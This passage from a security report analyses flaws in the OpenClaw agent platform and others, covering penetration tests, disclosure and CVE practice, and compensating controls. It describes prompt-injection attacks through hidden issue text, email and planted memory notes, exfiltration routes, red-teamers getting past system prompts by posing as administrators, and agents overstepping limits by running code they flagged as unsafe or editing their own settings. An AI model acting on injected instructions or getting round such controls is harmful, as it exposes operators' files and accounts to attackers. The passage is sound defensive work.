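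The comparison with operating systems predicts the failures fairly well. Operating systems give each process its own memory, but none of the four platforms had an equivalent for users or skills, and attacks succeeded in sixteen of the eighteen applicable isolation tests. On the three platforms that ran with some form of sandbox, only two of fifteen sandbox attacks succeeded, and the paper attributes both to minor mistakes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks were designed to test whether those mechanisms were present. The exceptions are more informative. NemoClaw filtered network connections, but its agent still messaged a third person, presumably because the message went through Telegram, which the filter had to allow.

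Niu and colleagues use a similar comparison to make a useful prediction about plugins, which they liken to extensions loaded into a kernel. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, regardless of the model, because their code never passed through it. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which does not load plugins supplied with skills.

The comparison does not hold inside the model's context, because a processor can mark part of its memory as data and refuse to execute anything stored there, while a model's context has no such marking. The paper suggests giving each tool call a fresh context that contains only the data it needs. This would help where tasks are separate, such as two users' conversations. But an agent that puts a forecast into a spreadsheet must at some point combine the request with something from the forecast page, and whatever it takes from the page could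 carry an instruction.

An operating system also records which user and process made each system call. In an agent, every tool call comes from the model, whether the owner, a colleague, a skill or a web page prompted it. A platform that treats the model as one untrusted user can limit what the model does, but it still can't determine whose rights should apply to the next call. Without that information, even a perfectly enforced rule must treat requests from the owner and a stranger the same way.

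### Penetration tests of two proprietary agents

If immature code explains OpenClaw's results, products from companies with formal reviews should do better. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two such products that the team at IBM Research attacked in 2025. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission and exploit any weakness they find to see how much access it gives them.

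One product was an assistant that found bugs in GitHub repositories and proposed fixes. It read an issue only after the repository's owner had tagged it, and its developers treated the tag as consent to anything the assistant then did. The testers showed that a stranger could add instructions to an issue that were invisible on the displayed page, so the owner could tag it without seeing them. The developers had also restricted the assistant to a list of approved commands, with some options forbidden, but some approved programs had lesser-known features that started other programs. This was the same kind of gap that `sort` opened in OpenClaw's allowlist. Once the testers could run their own code, weak isolation let them reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories.

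The second product let customers build agents and run their own code, so running code was not in itself a flaw. The flaws were in the container, which did not restrict outgoing connections and contained internal certificates and service addresses. Files could also survive from one session into another, where a different customer might find them. The model identified one piece of code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. Customers could also test tools through a debugging page that did not involve the model, so the model offered no protection there.

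These results make it hard to blame OpenClaw's weaknesses on haste or inexperience alone. The proprietary products also relied on incomplete command lists, a person's approval and weak separation between users. However, one team tested only two products, which is too few to show how common such faults are, and having the first product's source code sped up the team's work. The two studies complement each other because Pirch and colleagues tried one direct attack at a time and left out longer chains, while the IBM team followed a single malicious issue all the way to other people's repositories.

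Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's February 2026 design, without attacking it. They warned that under the defaults, a misled agent could in theory change its own code and settings. Pirch and colleagues later got the April version to do both, using direct requests from a contact rather than hidden instructions.

### Results on later releases

The four-platform test used a version of OpenClaw released shortly before the April fixes to the settings guard and the sandbox. Those fixes probably would not have changed the results. The guard restricts one tool, but an agent allowed to run any command can edit the settings file without that tool, and fixes to the sandbox have no effect while the sandbox is off.

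According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as of September 2026, commands still run on the host without approval by default. An agent outside the sandbox can also read every conversation on the gateway by default, including other users'. Operators can narrow this access, and the maintainers recommend separate gateways for people who don't trust each other. The attacks on secrets and credentials would therefore probably still work on an installation that keeps the defaults if the model complied, though only repeating the experiment could confirm this. The results for IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw are harder to apply to current versions, because all three projects began in February or March 2026 and their code may have changed a great deal since the test.

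## How OpenClaw's flaws were reported, numbered and patched

An OpenClaw operator's exposure to a known flaw depends largely on which version they run. Operators usually learn that they should upgrade through an advisory, a CVE record or a scanner that reads one of them. The advisories and records often appeared days or weeks after the fix. Many problems that researchers reported never received an advisory because the project doesn't count them as flaws.

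### From a private report to a fixed release

OpenClaw asks people to report flaws privately and to publish nothing until a fix exists. In early February, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026), a short page, named Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, as responsible for security. It asked for steps to reproduce the flaw and an assessment of its impact. The project had no bounty programme and no money to pay for reports, so researchers worked for public credit.

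A longer version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* lists eight things a report must contain, including a demonstrated impact and advice on how to fix the flaw. OpenClaw also requires reporters to state that the attack doesn't rely on hostile operators sharing a gateway, and to explain why none of the policy's exclusions applies. The maintainers may close a report that omits any of this.

The maintainers had reason to be strict. *OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, an essay from inside the project, recalls that developers used to stop everything else for a security advisory, which they can't do fifteen times a day. At the time of the essay, GitHub showed 109 reports rated critical, of which the maintainers had published 14 and closed 95 as invalid. Some of the rejected reports showed only that the agent runs commands, or that someone who already has the token can misuse it. The 87% rejection rate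 comes from the maintainers, who rejected the reports themselves, and it covers only critical reports, which are probably the most inflated.

The flaw in the chat command that edits the lists of permitted senders shows how quickly a flaw could be reported and patched. OpenClaw released version 2026.3.23 late on 23 March, and the report reproduced by GitLab confirms the flaw in that version on 24 March. The report identifies the faulty lines of code and explains how the flaw differs from those in three earlier advisories, one of which covered the same missing permission check in another chat command. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.24. OSV dates the advisory's entry in GitHub's reviewed database to 30 March. The entry included a CVE number, but its field for NVD's publication date was still empty on 10 April.

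At least one reporter disclosed a flaw publicly instead of using the private route. OSV's *CVE-2026-8305* cites a public GitHub issue and a submission to VulDB, an independent vulnerability database. Anyone watching the project's issues could have read about the flaw before the maintainers fixed it in version 2026.2.12.

### Who assigned the numbers and scores

Only organisations authorised by the CVE programme can assign CVE numbers, and VulnCheck assigned most of those for the OpenClaw flaws described here. It was still publishing OpenClaw records in June, when OSV's *CVE-2026-53830* (2026) appeared. That record describes how old passwords for incoming Slack and Zalo messages kept working after the operator had replaced them. VulnCheck also covers many other products, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-27566* (2026) counts 6,903 records from the company in 180 days, or about 38 a day. At that rate nobody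 can spend long on each flaw, which may help explain why some of its scores for similar OpenClaw flaws are hard to reconcile.

The record for CVE-2026-27566, the flaw in which OpenClaw failed to look inside some wrapper programs, credits tdjackey as the reporter. OpenClaw promises to credit reporters unless they prefer to stay anonymous. It doesn't pay bounties as Anthropic does, so this credit is most of what a researcher gets, which gives reporters some reason to file five related findings separately.

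The reporter then proposes a severity rating, the maintainers choose one for their advisory, and GitHub's database, VulnCheck and NVD may each publish another. These ratings can differ even when everyone understands the flaw in the same way. OSV's *GHSA-3x3x-h76w-hp98* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a permitted text filter write files. It scores 7.1 (high) under CVSS 3.1 and 6.0 (medium) under CVSS 4.0. CVSS 4.0 has a separate metric for whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the attacked system, and the scorer judged that this one does.

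VulnCheck answered no to that question for CVE-2026-27566. The two CVSS 4.0 assessments are otherwise identical, but CVE-2026-27566 scores 7.1, so one debatable answer makes the difference between a medium and a high rating. The answer is especially debatable for OpenClaw because both flaws mattered only if the operator had turned on the allowlist. One scorer can treat that as a special condition, while another can assume that anyone worried about an allowlist bypass has turned it on.

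If an operator orders her upgrades by score, these accidents of scoring will affect which flaws she fixes first. She would do better to compare the settings each flaw requires with her own, or to install every release.

### What 470 advisories measure

Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026, which came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February, about four a day. Another 150 followed by the end of that month, more than twelve a day, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the audit. The remaining 247 came by mid-April, about five a day.

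Suwansathit and colleagues sort the advisories by which part of OpenClaw each one concerns. Their table also includes an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories, which must date from partway through the second wave.

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
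| Passing tool calls to tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model's provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | 190 | 470 | 100% |

Parts of the paper's analysis still use the February figures, so the April column is the one to quote. The difference matters most for the command policy, which was the largest group in February and the third largest in April. Its count rose by 31, but it fell in rank because researchers found even more flaws elsewhere. Of the 280 new advisories, 165 concerned the gateway or the message channels. The gateway also had the most serious advisories, with 7 rated critical and 47 high.

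OpenClaw's large number of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. The project gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of taking its present name, and anyone can search its source code for mistakes. It also publishes advisories for fairly small flaws, including those that affect only an unusual setting. By contrast, a company can fix a hosted service on its own servers, and outsiders may never learn of the flaw unless the company discloses it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 617 security findings across six prominent open-source projects, an average of about a hundred each. These findings aren't equivalent to advisories, but they suggest that a determined search can turn up many problems in other projects too.

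Counting advisories can overstate the number of distinct mistakes. OpenClaw had fifteen channel adapters, each with its own code for checking senders. Several of them trusted a name that the sender could change, so the same mistake led to several advisories. If the adapters had shared one check, there would have been one advisory and one fix.

Attention explains how quickly researchers found OpenClaw's flaws, but it did not create them. Fifteen separate versions of a security check are a design fault, and each version is another chance for the developers to get it wrong. The repeated mistakes are better evidence of poor design than the number of flaws reported. If fewer people had looked, that number would have been smaller, but several chat commands would still have lacked the same permission check.

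The total number of advisories also does not measure risk. Only 11 concern the model's context, although attackers can control text there more easily than anything else. That count is probably low largely because of the project's rules about what counts as a flaw.

### Reports that the trust model excludes

OpenClaw counts a reported attack as a vulnerability only if it crosses a boundary that OpenClaw promises to enforce, such as authentication, an allowlist or a sandbox. Its current trust model excludes prompt injection on its own, attacks by one user of a shared gateway on another, and gateways exposed to the public internet. It also excludes complaints that commands run by default without prompting the user or that agents can read one another's sessions. OpenClaw treats installed plugins as trusted code, so a report about a plugin that steals files must show that the plugin also got around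 a check.

The maintainers can defend these rules on practical grounds, because a report that a promised boundary was crossed usually points to code that someone can repair, whereas a report that a web page misled the model does not. Operators can also learn from the rules what OpenClaw will not protect them from. The maintainers repeat these limits even in advisories for flaws they accept. In one that GitLab republished, for a flaw fixed in version 2026.5.2, they add that authenticated operators and installed plugins remain trusted unless they cross a separate boundary.

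Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* argues that the platform has no enforceable boundary between untrusted input, such as web pages and third-party skills, and the model's use of powerful tools. If that is right, the policy excludes attacks that this missing boundary allows.

The maintainers published an advisory when a misled model could get past the settings guard. But if a misled model deletes the operator's files under the default settings, that does not count as a vulnerability, because no rule was supposed to stop it. A project could therefore receive more valid reports after adding a safeguard, which is another reason not to compare platforms by counting advisories.

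Some exclusions also depend on who the attacker is. OpenClaw rejects reports in which an attacker writes malicious text into the agent's memory files and a later memory search returns it, because it considers anyone who can edit those files a trusted operator already. This reasoning holds for a person with an account on the host, but it is much less convincing when a misled model writes the text, since OpenClaw does not treat the model as trusted in its own advisories. In the four-platform test, a malicious skill overwrote OpenClaw's memory without any operator deciding to change it.

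OpenClaw has also widened its trust model. In May, it described a personal assistant for one user, and by July it also supported a team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw now calls the roles that limit each teammate "collaboration guardrails" and states that they do not isolate tenants. Yet the maintainers rated the missing permission check in the sender-list command as high severity when the caller had already authenticated to the gateway. They evidently treat some limits between authenticated callers as security boundaries, but a researcher would have trouble predicting which ones.

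An operator who suffers an attack may also be unable to tell whether the exclusions apply to it. Suppose her agent emails a customer list to a stranger. OpenClaw has a flaw to fix if the agent used a tool that her policy forbade, but not if a web page misled the model and every rule worked as documented. Nian and colleagues point out that even a log of thousands of events can leave such a question undecidable if it omits the one field that the rule depends on. In her case, that could be the policy in force when the agent sent the email, or the approval that let the call through. The project's test for a valid report is therefore hard to apply to a real incident unless the platform keeps good records.

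The exclusions are a sensible way to decide what the maintainers should patch, but operators shouldn't assume that excluded attacks are unlikely. The project could keep its test and also publish a list of known design weaknesses, without CVE numbers, so that researchers have somewhere to send well-argued reports of problems that no single code change would fix.

### From a fixed release to a CVE record

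OpenClaw's version numbers resemble dates, and in the spring they were close to the actual release dates. Version 2026.3.23 came out on 23 March, and version 2026.1.29 came out on 30 January. The version numbers therefore give a rough idea of how long three flaws had a fix but no published CVE record.

| Flaw | Fixed version | Release | CVE record published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-27566 (wrapper programs) | 2026.2.22 | 22 or 23 February | 19 March | 24 or 25 days |
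| CVE-2026-41330 (proxies and certificate checks) | 2026.3.31 | 31 March or 1 April | 20 April | 19 or 20 days |
| CVE-2026-42434 (choice of another machine) | 2026.4.10 | about 10 April | 5 May | about 25 days |

GCVE lists 23 February as the date CVE-2026-27566 became public, which fits the version number. Version 2026.3.31 can't have been released before 31 March, because the maintainers changed the code that day. OSV dates the corresponding CVE record to 20 April. The only evidence for the release date of 2026.4.10 is its version number. OSV dates the corresponding flaw's record to 5 May.

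Waiting for a CVE number may not have caused the delay. VulnCheck reserved CVE-2026-27566 on 20 February, before the fix came out, and published the record 27 days later. It may have reserved a block of numbers that day without this flaw in mind, so the date doesn't prove that VulnCheck knew about it. Another flaw was recorded faster. According to OSV's *GHSA-8mh7-phf8-xgfm* (2026), that flaw, fixed in version 2026.2.14, was in GitHub's reviewed database on 17 February and in NVD two days later.

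Many organisations find vulnerable software with a scanner that compares installed versions with a database. A scanner that relied only on CVE records would have missed CVE-2026-27566 for more than three weeks after the fix. One that also used GitHub's advisories could often have warned earlier. The sender-list flaw reached GitHub's reviewed database about six days after its fix. Judging by the version numbers, the advisories for the two settings-guard flaws came about five and twelve days after their fixes.

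Attackers don't have to wait for either database, because OpenClaw's code is public and anyone can compare a new release with the previous one to see what the developers fixed. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed a whole attack chain from such changes. Running an old version is therefore risky in the weeks before a CVE record appears, when a scanner based on CVE records won't detect the flaw.

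Judging by the version numbers, the maintainers had published eleven newer stable versions by the time the record for CVE-2026-27566 appeared. Anyone who had installed any of them was already safe from that flaw. The maintainers would probably say that operators should stay up to date, but eleven releases in under three weeks is a lot for a company that tests software before installing it. Such companies are also the most likely to rely on a scanner.

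A scanner that has a flaw's record can still give a misleading warning, because it normally checks the OpenClaw version but not the operator's settings. For example, it would warn about an allowlist bypass on a machine with no allowlist.

After the spring, OpenClaw's version numbers can no longer be read as release dates. There is a version 2026.6.34, although June has only thirty days, and version 2026.8.1 came out on 30 August. The CVE records of 17 July for environment variables list 2026.6.6 as the fixed version, but that number doesn't show how long before the records the fix was released.

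### Exposed servers, upgrades and real attacks

Several companies scan the internet for OpenClaw gateways that accept outside connections. Adding their totals together would count many servers more than once, because two scans in the same month find many of the same servers. A single scan can also count a server twice if its address changes. Repeated scans by one company using the same method are more useful, since they at least show whether the number is rising.

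Even if its total is correct, a scan mainly finds installations whose operators changed the default of accepting only local connections or put the gateway behind another server. It therefore misses most of the people who were at risk from the leaked gateway token. It also can't normally show whether an operator uses an allowlist or a sandbox.

Advisories and CVE records list the repaired version but not how many people upgraded to it. OpenClaw's developers may learn more about upgrades in future, because version 2026.8.1 can attach anonymous usage statistics to its daily check for updates. But only operators who opt in will send them, and those operators may also be more diligent about updating.

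There is little evidence of attacks using these flaws. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation of the token leak, CVE-2026-25253, although researchers had shown that the attack worked. In March, CISA recorded no exploitation of the wrapper flaw. GCVE lists a forecast for that flaw from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next thirty days. In October, the estimate was 0.4%, lower than for most other vulnerabilities.

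This is mildly reassuring, but an attack on a personal assistant can easily go unnoticed, because the victim is often one person with no security team and the attacker's commands look much like the agent's own work. A forecast based on reported attacks would also miss unnoticed ones.

There is firmer evidence of malicious activity in skills, which the exclusions largely cover. VirusTotal counted hundreds of malicious skills, none of which relied on these flaws. For someone who wanted to steal from OpenClaw users in February, writing a page of plausible instructions and waiting for people to install it was much easier than studying the allowlist for weeks to find a parsing mistake.

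### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

OpenClaw calls version 2026.8.1 its 2.0 release. According to TechSpot, 933 people contributed to it, and its more than 16,000 merged code changes are about half of all those the project had ever merged. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the security notes for the release, lists several hundred of these changes, many of which address flaws that already had advisories.

The approval system changed the most. An "always" approval can now be limited to the exact arguments and working directory that the operator reviewed, so permission to search a project for "TODO" need not extend to her tax folder. When a command runs a script, OpenClaw rechecks the script's contents before starting it. Commands inside a wrapper that OpenClaw can't interpret now need approval, as do some with escaped line breaks or abbreviated options for running code. These last changes cover commands much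 like those used in the February bypasses. They also correct a flaw behind several of those bypasses by requiring approval for more of the commands OpenClaw can't interpret.

The environment filter changed less. The notes include two more blocked variables for compiler tools, so the developers were still adding missing names to the blocklist after at least eight earlier rounds.

Other changes limit what an attacker can do with stolen or outdated access. Removing a paired device now ends its existing connections. When an operator points the Control UI at a different gateway, the page clears the old gateway's password before connecting, a second safeguard alongside the confirmation prompt from January. Third-party plugins now show the permissions they request, and prompt again if an update requests more. A new secret store can insert a password into an approved web request without showing it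 to the model.

The notes list several remaining weaknesses. The secret store doesn't encrypt its contents on disk, so a program that can read OpenClaw's folder can read the secrets. File checks catch more attempts to escape through symbolic links, but OpenClaw still checks a path and then uses it in a separate step, which leaves a small window for the kind of race that Cyera's researcher exploited. Commands still run directly on the host by default, so the improved sandbox protects only operators who turn it on.

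Many of the improvements also help existing users less than new ones. Sessions that began before the upgrade keep their old permissions unless someone sets a new mode, and plugins that were already active keep their access without a review. This avoids breaking working installations, but an operator who installed OpenClaw in January, when it was most popular, could upgrade to 2.0 and still have most of the permissions she started with. To get the full benefit, she would have to review her old sessions, approvals and plugins herself.

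The release is also hard for scanners to handle, because its notes list the fixes by code change, without CVE numbers or advisories. Some of these changes may have an advisory elsewhere, and others may only tighten an existing protection. An operator who waits for a CVE record before upgrading could miss both kinds, and would then have to install a large share of the project's changes at once when a record appeared.

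## Compensating controls for agents with host access

Any version of an agent platform may contain a flaw that nobody has fixed or even reported, so operators need compensating controls, which are safeguards that limit harm when the main control is missing, broken or not yet patched. Something outside the platform, such as the operating system, a firewall or an email provider, has to enforce these controls, because an attacker who gets past the platform's rules may be able to change anything the platform manages. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises putting the emergency stop, the network rules and the logs where the agent can't reach them. These controls also help when there is no outside attacker, since agents have crossed boundaries on their own while trying to complete a task.

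### A separate machine and a limited account

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and running it only on a virtual machine or second physical computer that nobody uses for daily work. A command that gets past the allowlist can then reach only the files and accounts the operator put on that machine, which limits the harm from most of the flaws in OpenClaw's command checks, environment filter and approvals. But a separate machine costs money and needs upkeep, and the assistant becomes less useful because the operator has to copy over every file they want help with. The separation also can't stop the agent from misusing an email account it is logged into, and sharing folders with the main computer weakens it, as the attack on Claude Cowork showed.

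Containers use fewer resources but isolate programs less well, because they share the host's kernel and a kernel flaw can let a program escape. For this reason, IMDA warns that basic containers may not isolate an agent well enough. Its warning also covers virtual machines, although they don't share the host's kernel.

The machine can also be temporary. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes Moltworker, a Cloudflare design that runs OpenClaw in a small virtual machine and discards the machine when the task ends. Any program an attacker left there would disappear. However, Moltworker keeps some data in separate storage so that the data survives restarts, and instructions planted in it could return with the next task.

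The operating system checks each attempt to open a file against the rights of the account that made it, whichever tool or command the agent used. If the operator gives OpenClaw its own ordinary account with access to only one or two folders, a misled model can't read her tax records, even if an allowlist entry for a search program is too broad. Such an account would also have blocked the trusted-directory attack on OpenClaw's safe bins, as long as it couldn't write to the folders where package managers install programs. The operator will have to fix some permission errors, and the agent won't be able to install system software. The account doesn't protect files the agent is supposed to use, and a flaw in the operating system can give the account administrator rights, as happened inside Cowork's virtual machine.

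### Credentials and network access

Services enforce the limits on the credentials they issue. A token that can only read one calendar can't delete events, whatever happens on the host, and if it expires after an hour, a thief can use it for an hour at most. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, recommends giving the agent a narrow, short-lived token when a task needs one and revoking it when the task ends. Some services offer only broad permissions, so this isn't always possible. A program that renews short-lived tokens may also hold a long-lived renewal token, and the NVIDIA team found such tokens within agents' reach. Even a narrow token lets an attacker misuse whatever access it grants.

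It is safer to keep the real credential away from the agent. IMDA describes a setup where the agent sends requests containing a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with a credential from a secure store. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, cites Gondolin as a virtual machine that works this way. If an attacker got the agent to print its environment variables, they would see only placeholders. Developers often put secrets in environment variables to avoid storing them on disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when a container runs only the operator's own code, but not when an agent can run commands there. The proxy is another system to maintain, and it has to handle the agent's traffic unencrypted to insert the secret, so anyone who takes over the proxy gets access to every account behind it. An attacker who controls the agent can also still send requests through the proxy, even though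 they can't steal the secret.

A firewall or proxy outside the agent's machine can also block connections to all but listed destinations. This blocks the simplest ways to steal data and stops an attacker from controlling the machine directly over the network. With these rules in place, the NVIDIA team had to work entirely through the agent, which was slower and less reliable because agents sometimes started refusing requests. IMDA prefers a proxy to a simple firewall allowlist because a proxy can also inspect requests and limit how many the agent sends.

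With these rules in place, web research and package installation fail until the operator permits the sites they need, and each permitted site may give an attacker a way to send data out. When the NVIDIA team couldn't send secrets over the network, it persuaded agents to write them in the chat. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend filtering both the network addresses and the messaging accounts an agent can contact.

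### Settings and logs the agent cannot change

The operating system can make the platform's settings, stored approvals and instruction files read-only for the agent's account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, recommends barring agents from changing their own privileges. Read-only files would have prevented a misled model that got past OpenClaw's settings guard from making changes that survived a restart. The gateway must not be able to write these files either, because several flaws let callers change approvals through it. The operator then has to edit the files from another account and can no longer store an "always" approval with one click.

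Memory is harder to protect because the agent has to write to it. In an example from IMDA, an attacker plants two notes in the agent's memory. One is an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the other is an instruction to export any combined dataset to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable, but an agent that follows both sends the data to the attacker. An operator who wants to keep the memory feature has to rely on the network rules to block the export.

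Logs need similar protection. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. To prevent this, the agent's machine can send each log entry to another computer, where that machine has no permission to change or delete anything. OpenClaw's default is much weaker. According to IMDA, it keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart.

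Separate logs don't stop an attack, and someone has to read them. The joint guidance warns that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, and that an attacker who acts through a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate. Logs can also contain private data, so Pirch and colleagues recommend recording selectively and limiting who can read them. Once an attacker controls the platform, they can make it send false entries. Records from the email provider or network proxy are then better evidence, because the agent doesn't write them.

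### An assistant that reads email and edits project files

Suppose an operator publishes manuals for a software product. She wants an assistant to read customers' questions and correct the manuals, so it must read email from strangers, edit files and run the program that turns the text into web pages. She could set it up like this:

| Part | Assignment | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | a virtual machine that shares no folders with her laptop | virtualisation software |
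| Account | an ordinary account used only by the assistant | operating system |
| Directories | write access to a copy of the manuals and the assistant's memory, but not to settings, approvals or instructions | operating system |
| Network | only a proxy, which allows the email service, the site that hosts the manuals and the model's provider | firewall outside the virtual machine |
| Email | read-only access to a separate mailbox, to which she forwards customers' questions | email service |
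| Manuals | permission to propose changes to one private project, but not to publish them | hosting site |
| Credentials | placeholders, which the proxy replaces with narrow tokens that expire within an hour where the service allows it | proxy and services |
| Approvals | she publishes changes and sends replies herself, from her laptop | hosting site and email service |
| Logs | copied immediately to a second machine | second machine |

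Inside the platform, she allowlists the page-building program and requires a prompt for any other command. She gives the assistant its tasks through the platform's web page, which only her laptop can reach, and doesn't connect a messaging service.

Suppose a stranger sends the assistant a question with hidden instructions. The model follows them, and a flaw in the command policy lets the attacker's program run without an approval prompt. The attacker might not need the flaw, because many page-building programs run scripts from the project folder, and the assistant can edit those scripts.

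The attacker's program can read the manuals and every question she has forwarded. It can also damage the assistant's copy of the manuals, but she can replace that from the hosting site. It can't open her tax records or her main mailbox, because neither is available on that machine. Access to the mailbox would have been especially dangerous because password-reset links for her other accounts arrive there.

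The program finds no real passwords, but it can still use the proxy to read new questions and propose changes. It can't connect to the attacker's server, so it has to send data to a permitted destination that the attacker can read. If the project were public, the program could put customers' emails in a proposed change for the attacker to read there. Because the project is private, the attacker might instead supply a key to their own account with the hosting site or the model's provider and have the program send the data there. Allowing only certain addresses wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker's account is at a permitted address, so the proxy also has to replace any credential it finds in a request and refuse requests for other projects.

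The attacker could also reach her laptop through the changes she reviews. A proposed change might include an altered script that would run with her full rights if she built the manuals there. Several of the coding-agent escapes worked this way. She can avoid this by building the manuals on another isolated machine and reading changes to scripts more carefully than changes to text. A link in a suggested reply could also contain a customer's data in its address, which would leak when someone opened the link.

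Planted memories would affect later tasks until she restored a clean copy. The attacker couldn't loosen the stored approvals, because the assistant's account can't write to them. To break out of the virtual machine, the attacker would probably need one flaw that gave the account administrator rights and another in the virtualisation software. They might also attack her browser through the platform's web page.

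If she had run OpenClaw on her laptop with its default settings and connected her main mailbox, the same email could have exposed all of her files and accounts, even if the platform had no flaws. With these controls, she could lose one project's files and some customers' questions. But she has to set up and maintain several systems, send every reply herself and do without web research. She could give web access to a second agent that can't read email, in line with IMDA's recommendation to use separate agents with narrow roles. Text passed between the two could still contain malicious instructions, as it did between OpenAI's two Codex runs.

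### Four failures NVIDIA kept finding

Over six months, NVIDIA's red team assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, most of them connected to a chat service. The agents it could exploit usually had some of the same four problems: too many people could use them, their tools could run any code, nothing restricted their outgoing connections, and they could read secrets in plain text. The most common problem was poor access control. Some agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone authorised to use the company's network.

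The team recommends limiting each agent to named users and giving it no more rights than the person making the request. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack. This is good advice for agents inside a company, but it doesn't help when an authorised user asks the agent to read an email containing an attacker's text. The advice is also hard to follow in OpenClaw, where everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its rights.

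NVIDIA regards arbitrary code execution as the most serious risk in an accessible agent and advises avoiding command tools where possible. The manuals' publisher could easily do without them if she built the pages somewhere else, but a coding agent would be much less useful without them. Even without a command tool, an agent that can write files may still change a start-up or settings file that another program later runs. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to block writes outside a folder from which nothing runs. A software project can't fully meet that condition because its files are programs.

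The team also tested systems that relied on the model to limit its own actions. The testers often got past a system prompt by presenting their requests as debugging or claiming to be an administrator, and one agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control. Some operators add a second model to review commands. The team found that these reviewers tend to approve software tests and package installations because developers run them all the time, although both can run an attacker's code. The joint guidance nevertheless recommends having a second agent check new tasks against policy. That seems reasonable as an extra filter, provided code outside any model still enforces the limits.

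NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells technology for running AI agents, and the post's summary names NVIDIA's OpenShell, alongside Docker, as a suitable sandbox. However, the four recommendations are consistent with what independent researchers found in other agents, and operators can follow them all without buying anything from NVIDIA. A bigger limitation is that the post describes its sample only as "multiple AI agents", so it can't show how common each failure is. OpenShell also doesn't protect the code that connects it to an agent platform, which is where the Claw Chain races occurred.

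### Microsoft and government guidance

Official advice on agents is recent. CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance from agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK on 1 May, and Singapore's case study followed two weeks later. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, issued further advice on 24 July. It recommends that organisations start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expand an agent's privileges later.

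These agencies and Microsoft broadly agree that operators should isolate agents, limit their permissions, require a person's approval for serious actions and monitor what they do. IMDA cites Microsoft's post and lists Microsoft among the companies whose experience it drew on, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. The advice rests mostly on established security practice. Measurements of how much each control reduces the harm from an attack on an agent would make it more useful.

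The advice differs more on whether to use agents at all. The joint guidance limits them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and Microsoft suggests that most organisations may do better not to deploy OpenClaw. Taken literally, the joint guidance would rule out most of what people want from a personal assistant, because email is usually sensitive. IMDA accepts that an assistant needs broad access to be useful, but wants operators to take on that risk deliberately, not through default settings they overlooked. IMDA's approach is probably more realistic for individuals, while the stricter rule suits a hospital or a power company, where one mistake could harm many people.

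Some of the joint guidance applies directly to the flaws in OpenClaw. It warns against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. It also recommends that agents stop and consult a person when a situation is unclear, and that operators automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Its advice to use denylists as hard constraints is less convincing, because OpenClaw's list of blocked environment variables repeatedly turned out to be incomplete.

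Microsoft links each of its recommendations to its own security products. The products may suit a company that already uses them, but a person with one virtual machine can follow most of the advice without them.

### One policy check for every request

Controls outside the platform can't identify the purpose of a request. A firewall can allow the assistant to contact the hosting site, but it can't detect whether the owner or a stranger's email prompted the visit. The platform is better placed to detect this, so it is worth improving even on a well-isolated machine.

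Suwansathit and colleagues attribute many of OpenClaw's flaws to the use of separate checks in each part of the platform. They propose a shared policy boundary, where every request would arrive in a fixed format that records its origin, and one check would determine whether that origin may take the requested action with the given arguments. In the chain of three flaws they describe, no single check covered the whole path from the model's tool call to the command on the node.

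When one OpenClaw agent sent a message to another, the platform stored it as though a user had written it, because model providers expect user and assistant messages to alternate. An attacker who misled one agent could therefore give another agent instructions that looked like a user's. The maintainers have since added a label that shows whether a message came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. Suwansathit and colleagues want such a label on every piece of text the model receives, so that the platform can consider an instruction's origin before it runs a tool.

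Even with labels, the platform can't reliably tell which text caused a tool call. The safest rule would give each call only the rights of the least trusted text in the context. That would work for the manuals, because an assistant that has read a stranger's email could still propose edits but couldn't change settings. It would work less well for the assistant that puts a weather forecast into a spreadsheet, because that assistant might need approval to save the file after reading a web page.

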